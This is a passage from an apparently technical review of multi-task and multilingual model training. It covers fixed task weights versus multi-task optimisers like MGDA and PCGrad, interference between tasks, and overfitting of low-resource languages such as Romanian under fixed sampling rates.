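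A pair of invented models shows how the two fronts can disagree:

| Model | French, training | Romanian, training | French, held-out | Romanian, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Romanian | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Less Romanian | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Neither model dominates the other on training loss, but the one trained on less Romanian has lower held-out loss in both languages. Xin and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in their real French–Romanian models, where the training losses formed a clear Pareto front and the held-out losses did not.

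In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) prove that, with enough data for each task, every model on the population front has a counterpart on the empirical front that is nearly as good on all tasks. They also show that the empirical front can include models that are far from the best available.

Their counterexample uses labels decided by coin tosses. One objective is the error rate, and the other is the simplicity of the model, measured by how often its prediction switches between 0 and 1. No model can predict a coin toss, so every model has a true error rate of one half, and only the simplest models, which never switch, are truly Pareto optimal. But on a finite training set, each extra switch lets the model fit a few more labels, so increasingly complicated models appear on the empirical front even though their true error is no lower.

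Súkeník and Lampert rule this out only under a strong condition, which fails whenever one of the losses has a floor above zero. Translation loss has such a floor because a sentence usually has several good translations, and no model can predict with certainty which one the human translator chose.

How far apart the two fronts are depends on the amount of data for each task. Wegel and colleagues give a bound for the model that exactly minimises the weighted training loss. With high probability, its weighted population loss is above the best achievable by no more than

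w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_K ε_K

where εᵢ is an error term for task i. Part of εᵢ is proportional to 1/√nᵢ. The rest measures how easily the network could fit random noise on nᵢ examples, and for many kinds of model it shrinks at the same rate. The French data is 67 times the size of the Romanian data, so if both parts shrink as 1/√nᵢ, the Romanian error term is √67, or about 8.2, times the French one. The table gives each language's contribution to the bound, with the French error term set to 1.

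| Romanian weight | French contribution | Romanian contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.45 | 3.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.09 | 4.59 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 7.36 | 7.46 |

The more weight a developer puts on the small task, the less the training loss guarantees about new sentences. Sampling Romanian more often does not help, because nᵢ counts distinct examples, and drawing the same sentence 300 times leaves it unchanged. The bound is only an upper limit, and for large networks such limits are usually far too loose to predict the actual loss. It also applies only to the weighted sum, so it can't be used to tell how the error divides between the languages. But under the bound, the small dataset is the main source of risk, even at a weight of 30%.

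### What a sweep measures

A sweep produces a measured trade-off curve, which consists of the losses that one training procedure reached at a series of weights. Many choices go into such a curve. Xin and colleagues, for example, trained 54 models for each pair of languages, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and the six learning rates, and plotted those that no other model in the sweep dominated. Every model had the same architecture, batch size and number of steps.

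The results also depend on which version of the model is saved. For the held-out curve, Xin and colleagues used the version chosen by early stopping on the two languages' average loss, but for the training curve they used the version from the final step. The two curves can therefore describe different versions of the same model, and a developer who cared mostly about Romanian might have saved a different one again.

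Changing any of these choices can move the curve. Xin and colleagues increased their network from three encoder and three decoder layers to twelve of each, raising the parameter count from 120 million to 187 million. On French and Chinese, the larger models' curves were better throughout. This fits the theorem, because a larger network has its own set of achievable losses and so its own front.

A different training procedure can also beat the fixed-weight curve with the same network. It may get closer to a minimum in the same number of steps, or reach a compromise in a dent in the front that fixed weights miss. It may also have higher training losses but lower held-out losses, for instance because it repeats the small dataset less. Choi and colleagues compare their two-stage method with models trained at fixed rates, and a win for the two-stage method would be compatible with the theorem.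 A method would contradict the theorem only if it dominated, on the training losses, a model known to be the global minimum of a positively weighted sum of those losses. A sweep cannot establish that any of its 120-million-parameter translation models is such a minimum.

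## Trade-offs between tasks that all have ample data

A Pareto trade-off describes French and Chinese better than French and Romanian. WMT has 26.0 million sentence pairs for Chinese, so even a long run overfits very little on either language. If French gets worse as Chinese takes a larger share of the batch, the likely cause is interference.

### Where interference comes from

In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) measure interference by comparing a shared model with one trained on a single task:

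score = (L_single − L_shared) / L_single

Both are held-out losses on that task. If the single-task model has a loss of 1.25 and the shared model 1.30, the score is −0.04, or 4% interference. A positive score means that transfer outweighs interference.

One source of these trade-offs is limited model capacity. Shaham and colleagues trained models to translate from English into Spanish and other languages, with 15 million Spanish pairs making up a fifth of the data. Interference with Spanish was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters, and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, the shared model was clearly better at Spanish than a Spanish-only model. The model size needed to avoid interference also depended on the amount of data. Interference began at the same mix of languages in a 44-million-parameter model trained on a quarter of the Spanish pairs as in a 176-million-parameter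 model trained on all of them.

A limited number of training steps can produce the same pattern. Shaham and colleagues trained for up to 100,000 steps. In the same number of steps, a model with a fifth of its examples in Spanish trains on a fifth as much Spanish as a Spanish-only model. Its higher loss may partly reflect that shortage. The improvement with model size doesn't rule this out, because larger models usually learn more from each example.

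The third possible source is conflict between gradients. Two tasks' gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that their cosine similarity is negative. A small step that lowers one task's loss along its own gradient then raises the other's. Training takes a combined step, however, and that can still help both. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, give the condition under which a small step on a weighted sum raises the loss on one task. With two tasks whose weighted gradients are g₁ and g₂, the loss on task 1 rises if

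cos φ < −|g₁| / |g₂|

where φ is the angle between them. At a cosine of −0.1, task 2's gradient would have to be more than ten times as long as task 1's.

Conflicts that strong seem to be rare in language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports cosines that seldom fell below −0.1 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on six languages, and that were mostly positive for a smaller model trained on six domains of English text. Small conflicts can add up across tasks, but five other gradients of equal length, each at a cosine of −0.1 to a task's gradient, would together cancel only half of that task's progress. Batch noise pulls measured cosines towards zero, so the true conflicts may be somewhat larger.

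### How MGDA and PCGrad work

Multi-task optimisers change the task weights, or combine the task gradients, during training. One is MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm that Hu and colleagues ran on the robot data. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. The proof in the previous section also covers competing tasks, so Sener and Koltun go too far when they claim that minimising a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete. Their argument is stronger where the Pareto front is non-convex or where trying many weights would take too much compute.

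At each step, MGDA computes a separate gradient for every task over the shared parameters. It then finds the weights, none negative and all summing to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. With two tasks, the weight on task 1 is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|²

cut off at 0 and 1. With more tasks, Sener and Koltun find the weights by an iterative search. If the shortest sum is longer than zero, a small enough step against it lowers every task's loss. If it is zero, no direction improves all the tasks at once, and MGDA stops. Such a point is called Pareto stationary, and it may not be Pareto optimal.

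PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020). It leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. If they do, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

It does the same for g₂, using the original g₁, and adds the results. With more than two tasks, it goes through the others in random order for each task. Yu and colleagues expect conflict to be harmful only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients.

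Suppose the two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 2). MGDA's formula gives task 1 a weight of 10/13. PCGrad turns the gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which add up to (0.5, 2.5). This sum equals 3g₁ + 1.25g₂, so task 1 has 71% of the weight. The table compares both methods with equal weighting, after rescaling each method's weights to sum to 1. The last two columns give the rate at which a small step lowers each loss.

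| Method | Weight on task 1 | Weight on task 2 | Fall in task 1's loss | Fall in task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 (a rise) | 3.00 |
| PCGrad | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| MGDA | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Any fixed weight on task 1 between 0.67 and 0.80 would also have lowered both losses at this step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the task losses. MGDA reweights them by construction. Apart from step length, then, these optimisers differ from fixed weights only to the extent that their weights change during training.

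### The French–Chinese experiment

Xin and colleagues tested whether those changes help, using MGDA, PCGrad and three other optimisers. GradNorm adjusts the weights to even out the sizes of the task gradients, IMTL looks for a combined gradient at the same angle to every task's gradient, and RLW draws random weights at every step.

The design favoured the optimisers because it encouraged interference between tasks. All the models translated from English, the direction in which earlier work had found the most interference. Xin and colleagues chose French and Chinese because the languages differ so much, and deliberately used a small network to make the tasks compete. Every method had the same batch size, number of steps (530,038) and grid of learning rates as the fixed-weight sweep, which again ran from 10% to 90% French. Even at the extremes of that range, a run makes only about 12 passes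 over the French data or 19 over the Chinese.

The fixed-weight models formed a clear trade-off curve in both training and held-out loss, and every optimiser's results fell on it. A developer could have matched any of them by choosing a suitable sampling rate. In most runs of PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL, the task weights barely moved during training, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights. French paired with German gave similar results, but French with Romanian did not, because Romanian overfitted.

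The optimisers did reach different points on the trade-off curve, so their ranking depends on how much each language counts towards the score. MGDA beats PCGrad and GradNorm if French counts for 90% and Chinese for 10%, but loses to both if the languages count equally. A paper that reports a single average can therefore make one optimiser look better when it has only reached a different trade-off. At every weighting Xin and colleagues tried, the best fixed sampling rate beat all three optimisers.

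Computing a gradient for each task also slows training. The small network trained at 11.52 steps a second with fixed weights and 4.81 with MGDA. Xin and colleagues' deepest network, which improved the whole curve, trained at 5.48 steps a second with fixed weights, slightly faster than the small network with MGDA. Unlike MGDA, though, the deeper network would also need more compute to run after training.

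### How tuning can create a winner

If optimisers only pick points on the same curve, the gains in earlier papers need another explanation. Xin and colleagues suspect poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try just three learning rates, each ten times the last, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches, multiplying all three rates by a different whole number from 1 to 9, and kept the best result from each. The spread of those results was six to seven times the spread from rerunning the best learning rate with different random seeds. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore does little to rule out that a gain came from a lucky choice of learning rates.

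Published results on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, vary widely. Five earlier papers report average errors for MGDA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. When Xin and colleagues tuned every method themselves, the test errors were 9.23% for fixed weights, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA, a much smaller spread than that of the published MGDA results. They suspect that some papers reported errors on the validation data used to choose the model. In their own runs, the fixed-weight error was 8.73% on the validation data, compared with 9.23% on the test data.

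### Equal weights and regularisation

Kurin and colleagues compared the optimisers with an even simpler baseline, the equally weighted sum of the task losses. They tested on three image benchmarks (Multi-MNIST, CelebA and Cityscapes) and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. To limit overfitting, they used early stopping, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They tuned the weight decay separately for each optimiser on CelebA.

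No optimiser consistently beat equal weights. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped on Multi-MNIST, with ten runs per method, and on CelebA, with three. Three runs can cast doubt on a large advantage but not a small one. The difference in training time was much clearer. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than equal weights, although on Cityscapes it took only 30% longer. With 50 robot tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop (which randomly masks conflicting parts of the gradients) each took more than a week.

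Their explanation is that the optimisers act as regularisers, reducing overfitting. When they removed dropout and weight decay on CelebA, the equal-weight model overfitted earlier than the models trained with the optimisers. It could still match them with early stopping, and adding weight decay delayed its overfitting much as the optimisers did. MGDA can stop at any point where no direction improves every task, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. Consistent with this, the gradient of the summed loss stayed larger late in training with the optimisers, especially MGDA and IMTL. These optimisers had stopped short of the minimum, which limits overfitting much as early stopping does.

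Xin and colleagues attribute the optimisers' results to weak baselines and to the optimisers reaching different points on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights. For French and Chinese, this explanation fits better than regularisation, because there was little overfitting to prevent and the optimisers also matched fixed weights on training loss. Regularisation is more plausible on CelebA, where overfitting was substantial. The two explanations are compatible, and Kurin and colleagues describe Xin's results as complementary to their own.

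The two studies differ more over whether the weights need tuning. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, whereas most of Xin and colleagues' best models had a low weight on labelling. The way Kurin and colleagues saved models may explain part of the difference. For each Cityscapes metric, they took the version of the model that did best on it, so a single run could supply different models for different tasks. This removes some of the competition between tasks that weights are normally used to balance.

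### A law for the effect of a task's weight

If fixed weights trace the curve, it would help to predict the curve without training dozens of models. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained over 200 models on pairs of translation tasks. The models had from 20 million to a billion parameters, not counting word embeddings, and each direction out of English had 600 million sentence pairs. For a model with N parameters and a sampling rate of p on task i, the held-out loss closely followed

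Lᵢ(N; p) = βᵢ(p) N^(−αᵢ) + Lᵢ^∞

Here Lᵢ^∞ is the floor on the loss, which remains however large the model is, αᵢ sets how quickly the loss approaches that floor as the model grows, and βᵢ(p) sets how far above it the loss starts. Changing the sampling rate affected only βᵢ(p). Doubling the model's size therefore shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion at any sampling rate.

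The law also gives each task an effective share of the model, fᵢ(p). A shared model with N parameters does as well on task i as a single-task model with fᵢ(p)N parameters:

Lᵢ(N; p) = βᵢ(1) (fᵢ(p) N)^(−αᵢ) + Lᵢ^∞

Fernandes and colleagues estimate the share with the formula

fᵢ(p) = p + c₁ p^(c₂) (1 − p)^(c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fitted numbers. The first term is the task's own sampling rate, and the second is the benefit of sharing a model. For translation out of English, the benefit was small over most of the range, so a task with half the samples did roughly as well as it would with a model half the size to itself. At a rate of 5%, the benefit was large in relative terms. German then did as well as in a German-only model with more than 15% of the parameters. For translation into English, the corresponding figure was over 30%.

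To see the shape of the curve, suppose that fᵢ(p) = p and that αᵢ = 0.3 for both tasks, a value chosen for illustration. The table shows each task's loss above its floor, relative to that of a single-task model of the same size.

| Sampling rate of task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 70% | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 2.00 |

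Raising task 1's weight from 10% to 30% reduces its excess loss by 28% and increases task 2's by 8%. Beyond 50%, each increase in task 1's weight raises task 2's excess loss by more than it reduces task 1's.

These results suggest that limited model capacity is the main source of interference when data are plentiful. Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in German performance between training alongside Chinese and training alongside French. If conflict between unlike languages were important, German should have done worse with Chinese. The number of training steps still mattered for rarely sampled languages, which converged slowly. Their results had to be corrected even though most of the models trained for 500,000 steps and the largest for a million.

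A later study, *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), extends the idea to general language models trained on many languages. It finds that the loss for a family of languages depends on its own sampling rate and not on how the rest of the mix is divided. The best rates for models with 85 million parameters also worked well at 1.2 billion, so developers can search for them on small models.

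Fernandes and colleagues restrict their law to tasks with ample data. The law has no term for dataset size or repetition count, and in the range they studied, a higher sampling rate always lowers a task's loss. It therefore cannot describe a task whose loss rises with more training.

### Newer optimisers and automatic weights

The dispute has continued, but some recent work tries to find good fixed weights with little compute instead of replacing them. In *AutoScale*, for example, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained models with 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better sets kept the weighted task gradients similar in size. For the first 20% of training, their method adjusts the weights every 50 steps to achieve this or a related property, such as a low condition number (which is lowest when the weighted gradients are equal in size and at right angles). It then averages the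 last ten sets of weights and keeps that average fixed for the rest of the run.

The comparison in *AutoScale* also includes fixed weights found by search, using the best of 20 trials. These are the average changes in performance relative to single-task models, where a lower number is better:

| Method | NuScenes (driving) | CityScapes (streets) | NYUv2 (indoor scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
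| Best of ten optimisers | 0.63% | −0.92% | −6.35% |
| AutoScale, low condition number | −0.37% | −0.03% | −5.67% |
| Fixed weights, best of 20 trials | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |

The searched weights beat all ten optimisers on every dataset, and a different optimiser came closest each time. This supports Xin and colleagues, although the searched weights benefit somewhat from luck because they are the best of 20 trials. The search takes a lot of compute, since a single NuScenes run takes 156 hours. AutoScale is most useful there, because it comes close to the searched weights in one run. Yang and colleagues' main text describes no matching search over learning rates, so they tested task weights more thoroughly than learning rates.

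*SIMS*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger case for replacing the weighted sum. Multiplying a task's loss by ten, as a change of units might do, leaves the Pareto optimal models unchanged but can send training towards a very different one. SIMS compares the current model with a second set of parameters and measures how far the second could lower the logarithm of every loss at once. A constant multiplier adds the same amount to the logarithm of both models' losses, so it cancels. SIMS then trains the model to minimize this possible improvement.

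Chen and colleagues report that SIMS improved on a standard shared network by an average of 25.44% on NYUv2 and 30.78% on CityScapes, against 22.34% and 19.59% for equal weights. The larger advantage, on CityScapes, is weaker evidence than it looks, because equal weights gave slightly better segmentation (88.24 against 87.91) and much worse depth estimates. The two models may therefore just reflect different trade-offs between the tasks. A higher fixed weight on depth would help test this, but the baselines include no tuned fixed weights. On NYUv2, SIMS did better than equal weights on all three tasks, which is harder to explain as a different trade-off. Still, all the models in the main comparison used one learning rate, 0.0001, and another set of fixed weights might also have beaten equal weights on all three tasks.

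Khosrowshahli and colleagues report mixed results from applying optimisers to the separate parts of a single task's loss. For an image model trained to reconstruct faces and keep its internal code simple, a version of MGDA lowered the error score for reconstructions from 79.0 to 46.6. Lowering the fixed weight on simplicity might have had a similar effect, but they did not trace the full trade-off. Another optimiser, UPGrad, improved one version of a related image model and made another worse. The optimisers increased running time by 2% to 64%.

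Poor tuning can hurt the optimisers too. *NTKMTL* (2025) traces weak results on QM9, a benchmark with 11 molecular properties to predict, to shared code that reduced the learning rate too quickly. With better settings for every method, the results for equal weights and PCGrad changed little relative to single-task models, but several methods that adapt their weights improved markedly. Preset learning rates remain common. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026), for example, sets one starting rate per benchmark for Adam and another for Muon. A fair test of a new optimiser would search learning rates equally thoroughly for it and for fixed weights, and would also sweep the fixed weights, as Xin and colleagues did for French and Chinese.

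## Why a data-poor task overfits at a fixed sampling rate

When every task has ample data, raising a task's sampling rate lowers its loss. With only 610,320 English–Romanian pairs, a higher rate can raise the loss instead. Choi and colleagues trace this to a conflict over when to stop training. Spelled out in full, their argument runs:

1. The tasks train together, so the run that improves French also keeps training the model on Romanian.
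2. French needs many steps.
3. At a fixed rate, the model draws Romanian pairs throughout the run, so it meets the same ones again and again.
4. After enough repetition, the held-out loss on Romanian rises.
5. The run has to produce one model for both languages, so training cannot stop earlier for Romanian than for French.

A run long enough for French is therefore too long for Romanian. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) likewise notes that when developers sample small languages more often, the model can overfit them before it converges on the large ones.

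### Steps and passes

Choi and colleagues write that high-resource tasks need "many more epochs to converge". But measured in epochs, or passes over the data, French gets far less training than Romanian. These are the counts for a run of 450,000 steps with batches of 1,024 pairs:

| Romanian rate | Passes over Romanian | Passes over French |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 151 | 9.0 |
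| 40% | 302 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 453 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 680 | 1.1 |

So French needs more steps than Romanian but fewer passes over its data. At a Romanian sampling rate of 40%, one pass over the Romanian data takes about 1,500 steps, while one pass over the French data takes about 66,500.

The number of steps French needs depends on the translation quality required. At the same 40% rate, the model completes 20 passes over Romanian after about 30,000 steps. By then, the number of French pairs it has drawn is less than half the size of the French dataset. A developer could stop training there, but the French would be much worse. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar difference in timing. Its low-resource languages often overfitted or stopped improving within the first 50,000 to 100,000 updates, while the higher-resource pairs usually did not overfit.

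### Evidence that repetition is the cause

Choi and colleagues also trained the same small network on French and Chinese for 600,000 steps. All nine sampling rates gave models on the trade-off curve, for both training loss and held-out loss. Even with Chinese sampled at 90%, that run makes only about 21 passes over the Chinese data. Romanian gets 75.5 passes even at its lowest rate, and some of the nine models trained with it were off the curve because they had overfitted. The higher rates also led to overfitting with Hindi, which has 313,748 pairs and gets about 114 passes at its lowest rate in a run of 350,000 steps.

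These pairs differ in language as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, avoided this problem by cutting one collection of German text down to several sizes. They found that the start of overfitting depended on the repetition count, regardless of which combination of dataset size and sampling rate produced it.

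Chung and colleagues show the effect of repetition in much larger models. They tracked held-out loss on English and Yoruba, the largest and smallest languages in their corpus, in Large, XL and XXL models. The XXL model has about 13 billion parameters. After 250,000 steps at τ = 3.33, the Large model showed no clear overfitting on Yoruba, the XL model overfitted slightly, and the XXL model overfitted clearly. A Large model trained for a million steps also began to overfit, after about 300,000 steps.

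In the longer run, the repetition count kept growing while the model's size, the dataset and the sampling rate stayed the same. Chung and colleagues report that a full budget of a trillion tokens repeats the smallest languages more than 100 times, which lets us estimate the count at which overfitting began. By step 300,000, the Large model had used about 15% of that budget, or roughly 15 passes over those languages. The XXL model was overfitting by step 250,000, after roughly 12 passes.

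Chung and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overlooked the problem because it compared sampling rates on smaller models or in shorter runs. Choi and colleagues' experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model may be open to a similar objection. They trained it on five languages at τ = 3.33, a temperature they had picked in smaller-scale trials, and the model overfitted the small languages before English had converged. If larger models overfit sooner, the best temperature for 13 billion parameters may be lower, and a better choice of fixed rates might have avoided some of the overfitting.

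### A rate low enough to avoid overfitting

Suppose a model can make r* passes over a small dataset before its held-out loss starts to rise. If the dataset has D examples and the model draws from it at a rate of p, for T steps with batches of B examples, it avoids overfitting as long as

pBT / D ≤ r*

or, rearranged to give the rate,

p ≤ r*D / (BT)

Some rate above zero satisfies this condition, however small the dataset or long the run. If Romanian is limited to 20 passes, the top of the range that Sedova and colleagues report for scarce text mixed with plentiful text, the highest safe rate is 20 × 610,320 / 460,800,000, or about 2.6%. That puts about 27 Romanian pairs in each batch, compared with 15 under proportional sampling.

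The five premises therefore show only that Romanian overfits at any sampling rate above the ceiling. They don't rule out a fixed rate below it that would serve both languages well.

The ceiling also depends on the length of the run. Doubling the run to 900,000 steps would halve the ceiling to 1.3%, slightly less than Romanian's natural share of the data. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports this pattern in language models trained with a small amount of high-quality text mixed into their data. Without a control for repetition, the best share for the scarce text fell as the training budget grew, at every model size. A rate that works well in a short trial can therefore be too high for the full run.

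### What a low rate costs

The case against fixed rates also depends on the model learning less from each example when the sampling rate is low. If the model learned equally well from a Romanian example at any rate, the ceiling would solve the problem. Twenty passes spread over 450,000 steps would do as much for Romanian as 20 passes over 30,000 steps, and French would make up more than 97% of every batch.

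The main evidence is Choi and colleagues' sweep of fixed sampling rates for French and Romanian. At each sampling rate, they tried five learning rates and recorded only the losses at the end of training. The final held-out loss on Romanian was lowest when Romanian was sampled at a rate of 40%. Above that, the harm from overfitting outweighed the benefit of more training on Romanian.

These final losses do not show on their own how much the model learns from each example, because a run at 40% draws four times as many Romanian pairs as a run at 10%. The training curves are more direct evidence. Romanian training loss fell more slowly at low rates, and Choi and colleagues conclude that higher rates use the data more efficiently.

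One possible reason is that French dominates the batch at a low Romanian rate, so many of the changes to the shared parameters may undo what the model has just learned about Romanian. Some of the apparent inefficiency of low rates may also come from the learning rate schedule. Choi and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 40,000 steps and then lowered it gradually to zero. A run at 40% draws its first 46 million Romanian pairs in the first quarter of training, when the learning rate is mostly high. A run at 10% needs all of training to draw the same number, so it processes many of them when each step changes the model very little.

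The sweep also tested no sampling rate below 10%, almost four times the 2.6% ceiling, so it does not show how much Romanian quality a developer would lose by staying within 20 passes. The loss would probably be substantial, since Romanian did better at 40% than at 10%, and a rate of 2.6% would give it even less training.

The best model in the sweep made 302 passes, about 15 times the assumed limit of 20, so that limit clearly does not apply to every model. Romanian loss may still have started to rise before the end of that run, and a measurement taken only at the end would miss its lowest point. Choi and colleagues' translation model was small, and they trained it with dropout and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. It should therefore overfit more slowly than the much larger models that Chung and colleagues trained.

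Low sampling rates also cause problems in large language models. With proportional sampling, Chung and colleagues' models had a much higher held-out loss on Yoruba than on English, and making the model larger did little to close the gap. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the languages, but they attribute the high losses on small languages at low temperatures to too little sampling. The harm may also not grow gradually as the rate falls. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in how much a model learns from a source as its share of the mixture varies.

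This further premise makes the argument against fixed rates much stronger. A low Romanian sampling rate makes poor use of the Romanian data, while a high rate repeats it too often by the time training on French has finished. Choi and colleagues' two-phase training is meant to avoid both problems by using a high Romanian rate for only a short time.

### Tasks with equal data can also peak at different times

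Caruana (1997) had already warned in *Multitask Learning* that jointly trained tasks train and overtrain at different rates, so they reach their best performance at different times. The tasks in that work usually shared the same training examples, so unequal amounts of data were not the cause.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found a similar problem in networks that classify videos from both pictures and sound. Although both inputs came from the same clips, the audio network overfitted the most and the video network the least. On Kinetics, a collection of human-action clips, a network that used both inputs was 71.4% accurate, compared with 72.6% for one that used only the pictures. Stopping training early to limit overfitting on the audio side tended to leave the visual side under-trained.

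Koh and colleagues saw the same thing when they fine-tuned language models on ten question-answering and reasoning datasets. In one model, performance on AQUA-RAT (algebra problems) peaked after 1.25 passes, while performance on SciQ (science questions) peaked after 2.75. In a related test, all ten datasets had 1,800 examples and equal weight. When they removed the first dataset to overfit, the best stopping points for the other nine moved by an average of 0.91 passes.

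The limit r* therefore varies between tasks, and a small dataset is only one reason a task reaches it early. The limit can also change with the rest of the mixture, so a developer cannot measure it once per task and reuse the value in every run.

Caruana's remedy was to slow down the tasks that learned fastest. After a first training run with equal learning rates for all tasks, the developer lowers the rates for the fast ones and trains again. A few rounds were usually enough to bring most tasks to their peak at about the same time. Lowering the Romanian sampling rate to its ceiling follows the same logic, and the settings can stay fixed during each run. Wang and colleagues also had success with fixed weights. They based each weight on how much an input improved held-out performance and how much it overfitted:

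wᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / Oᵢ²

Here Gᵢ is the improvement in held-out loss over a stretch of training, and Oᵢ is the growth in the gap between held-out and training loss. In a comparison of training methods, weights fixed throughout training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%, and recalculating them during training raised it to 75.8%, so fixed weights delivered most of the gain. This is weaker evidence about Romanian, because sound and pictures are two sources of information for one task, and neither was short of data relative to the other.

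### Saving a separate model for each task

Using one model for every task is partly a choice. Caruana recommended applying early stopping to each task separately, by saving a copy of the network whenever a task reaches its best performance. On this view, the purpose of training tasks together is for each task to benefit from what the network learns on the others, not to reduce the number of models.

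A translation service could save one copy of the model when it translates Romanian best and another when it translates French best, but with a hundred languages the service might need to store and run a hundred copies.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying the Convergences in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much held-out loss increases when one version of a model is used for every language. For each language, they subtracted the loss of the version that was best for that language from the loss of the version with the best average across languages. On a WMT collection with three high-data and three low-data languages, the differences added up to 0.75 for translation into English and 1.09 for translation out of English, or about 0.13 and 0.18 per language. The average difference was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.08, on two collections of TED talks that had less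 data and divided it more evenly among languages.

These figures may understate what a well-timed run could achieve for a small language. The learning rate is usually still high when an early copy is saved, and a run that had lowered it by then might reach a lower loss. An early copy has also trained less on the large languages, so it has had less opportunity for transfer. Caruana cautioned that overtraining on one task can cause overtraining on another, because the two share part of the network. A French copy saved late in the run could therefore suffer from earlier overfitting on Romanian.

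To keep a single model, Huang and colleagues save the best version so far for each language. When the current model falls behind the saved version on a language, they train it on both that version's predictions and the human translations. The final model still compromises between languages, but the method reduced the total loss gap by 57% on average. On the WMT data, it raised the average BLEU score by 0.81 points for translation into English and 0.69 for translation out of English, with gains for both small and large languages. In one experiment, the basic version of the method increased training time from 5.7 to 7.6 hours.

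### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation can let a model make more passes over its data before it overfits. If it raised that limit far enough for Romanian, a high fixed sampling rate would do no harm even in a long run. Choi and colleagues tested this by raising dropout above their usual 10%, but it did not improve Romanian as much as their two-phase method did. In Wang and colleagues' video experiments, dropout raised the combined network's accuracy by 1.5 points, to only 0.3 points above that of the network that used pictures alone.

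*Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale, 2022) looks for more effective ways to regularise mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This design gives a model far more parameters without a matching increase in computation, but the extra parameters also make it easier to memorise small datasets. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise finds that overfitting to repeated data grows with the total number of parameters, whether a model has more experts or larger ones.

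Elbayad and colleagues compared an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters with a version that had 64 experts in every other layer, training both on 110 translation directions for 100,000 steps. The table gives average chrF++ scores for translation out of English. chrF++ measures overlap with a human translation in characters and words, and higher is better. The smallest languages are those with fewer than 100,000 publicly available sentence pairs.

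| Model | All languages | Smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no dropout | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Experts, no dropout | 43.3 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary, tuned dropout | 43.7 | 33.1 |
| Experts, tuned dropout | 44.3 | 32.5 |
| Experts, tuned dropout and expert masking | 44.7 | 33.4 |

Tuning dropout raised the mixture-of-experts model's score on the smallest languages by 2.8 points, a large gain. The model still did worse on those languages than the ordinary model, although it did better on average. Over the 100,000 training steps, it continued to overfit badly on Kongo, one of the smallest languages, but did not overfit on French.

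Expert masking, which drops the experts' output for a random share of tokens, recovered another 0.9 points on the smallest languages and lowered scores on the large ones by only 0.1. Regularising the parts of the network most prone to memorising can therefore reduce the conflict between small and large tasks. The ceiling on the sampling rate still depends on training length, however. It rises in proportion to r*, but doubling the number of steps halves it.

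## Why the trade-off curve bends back when one task has little data

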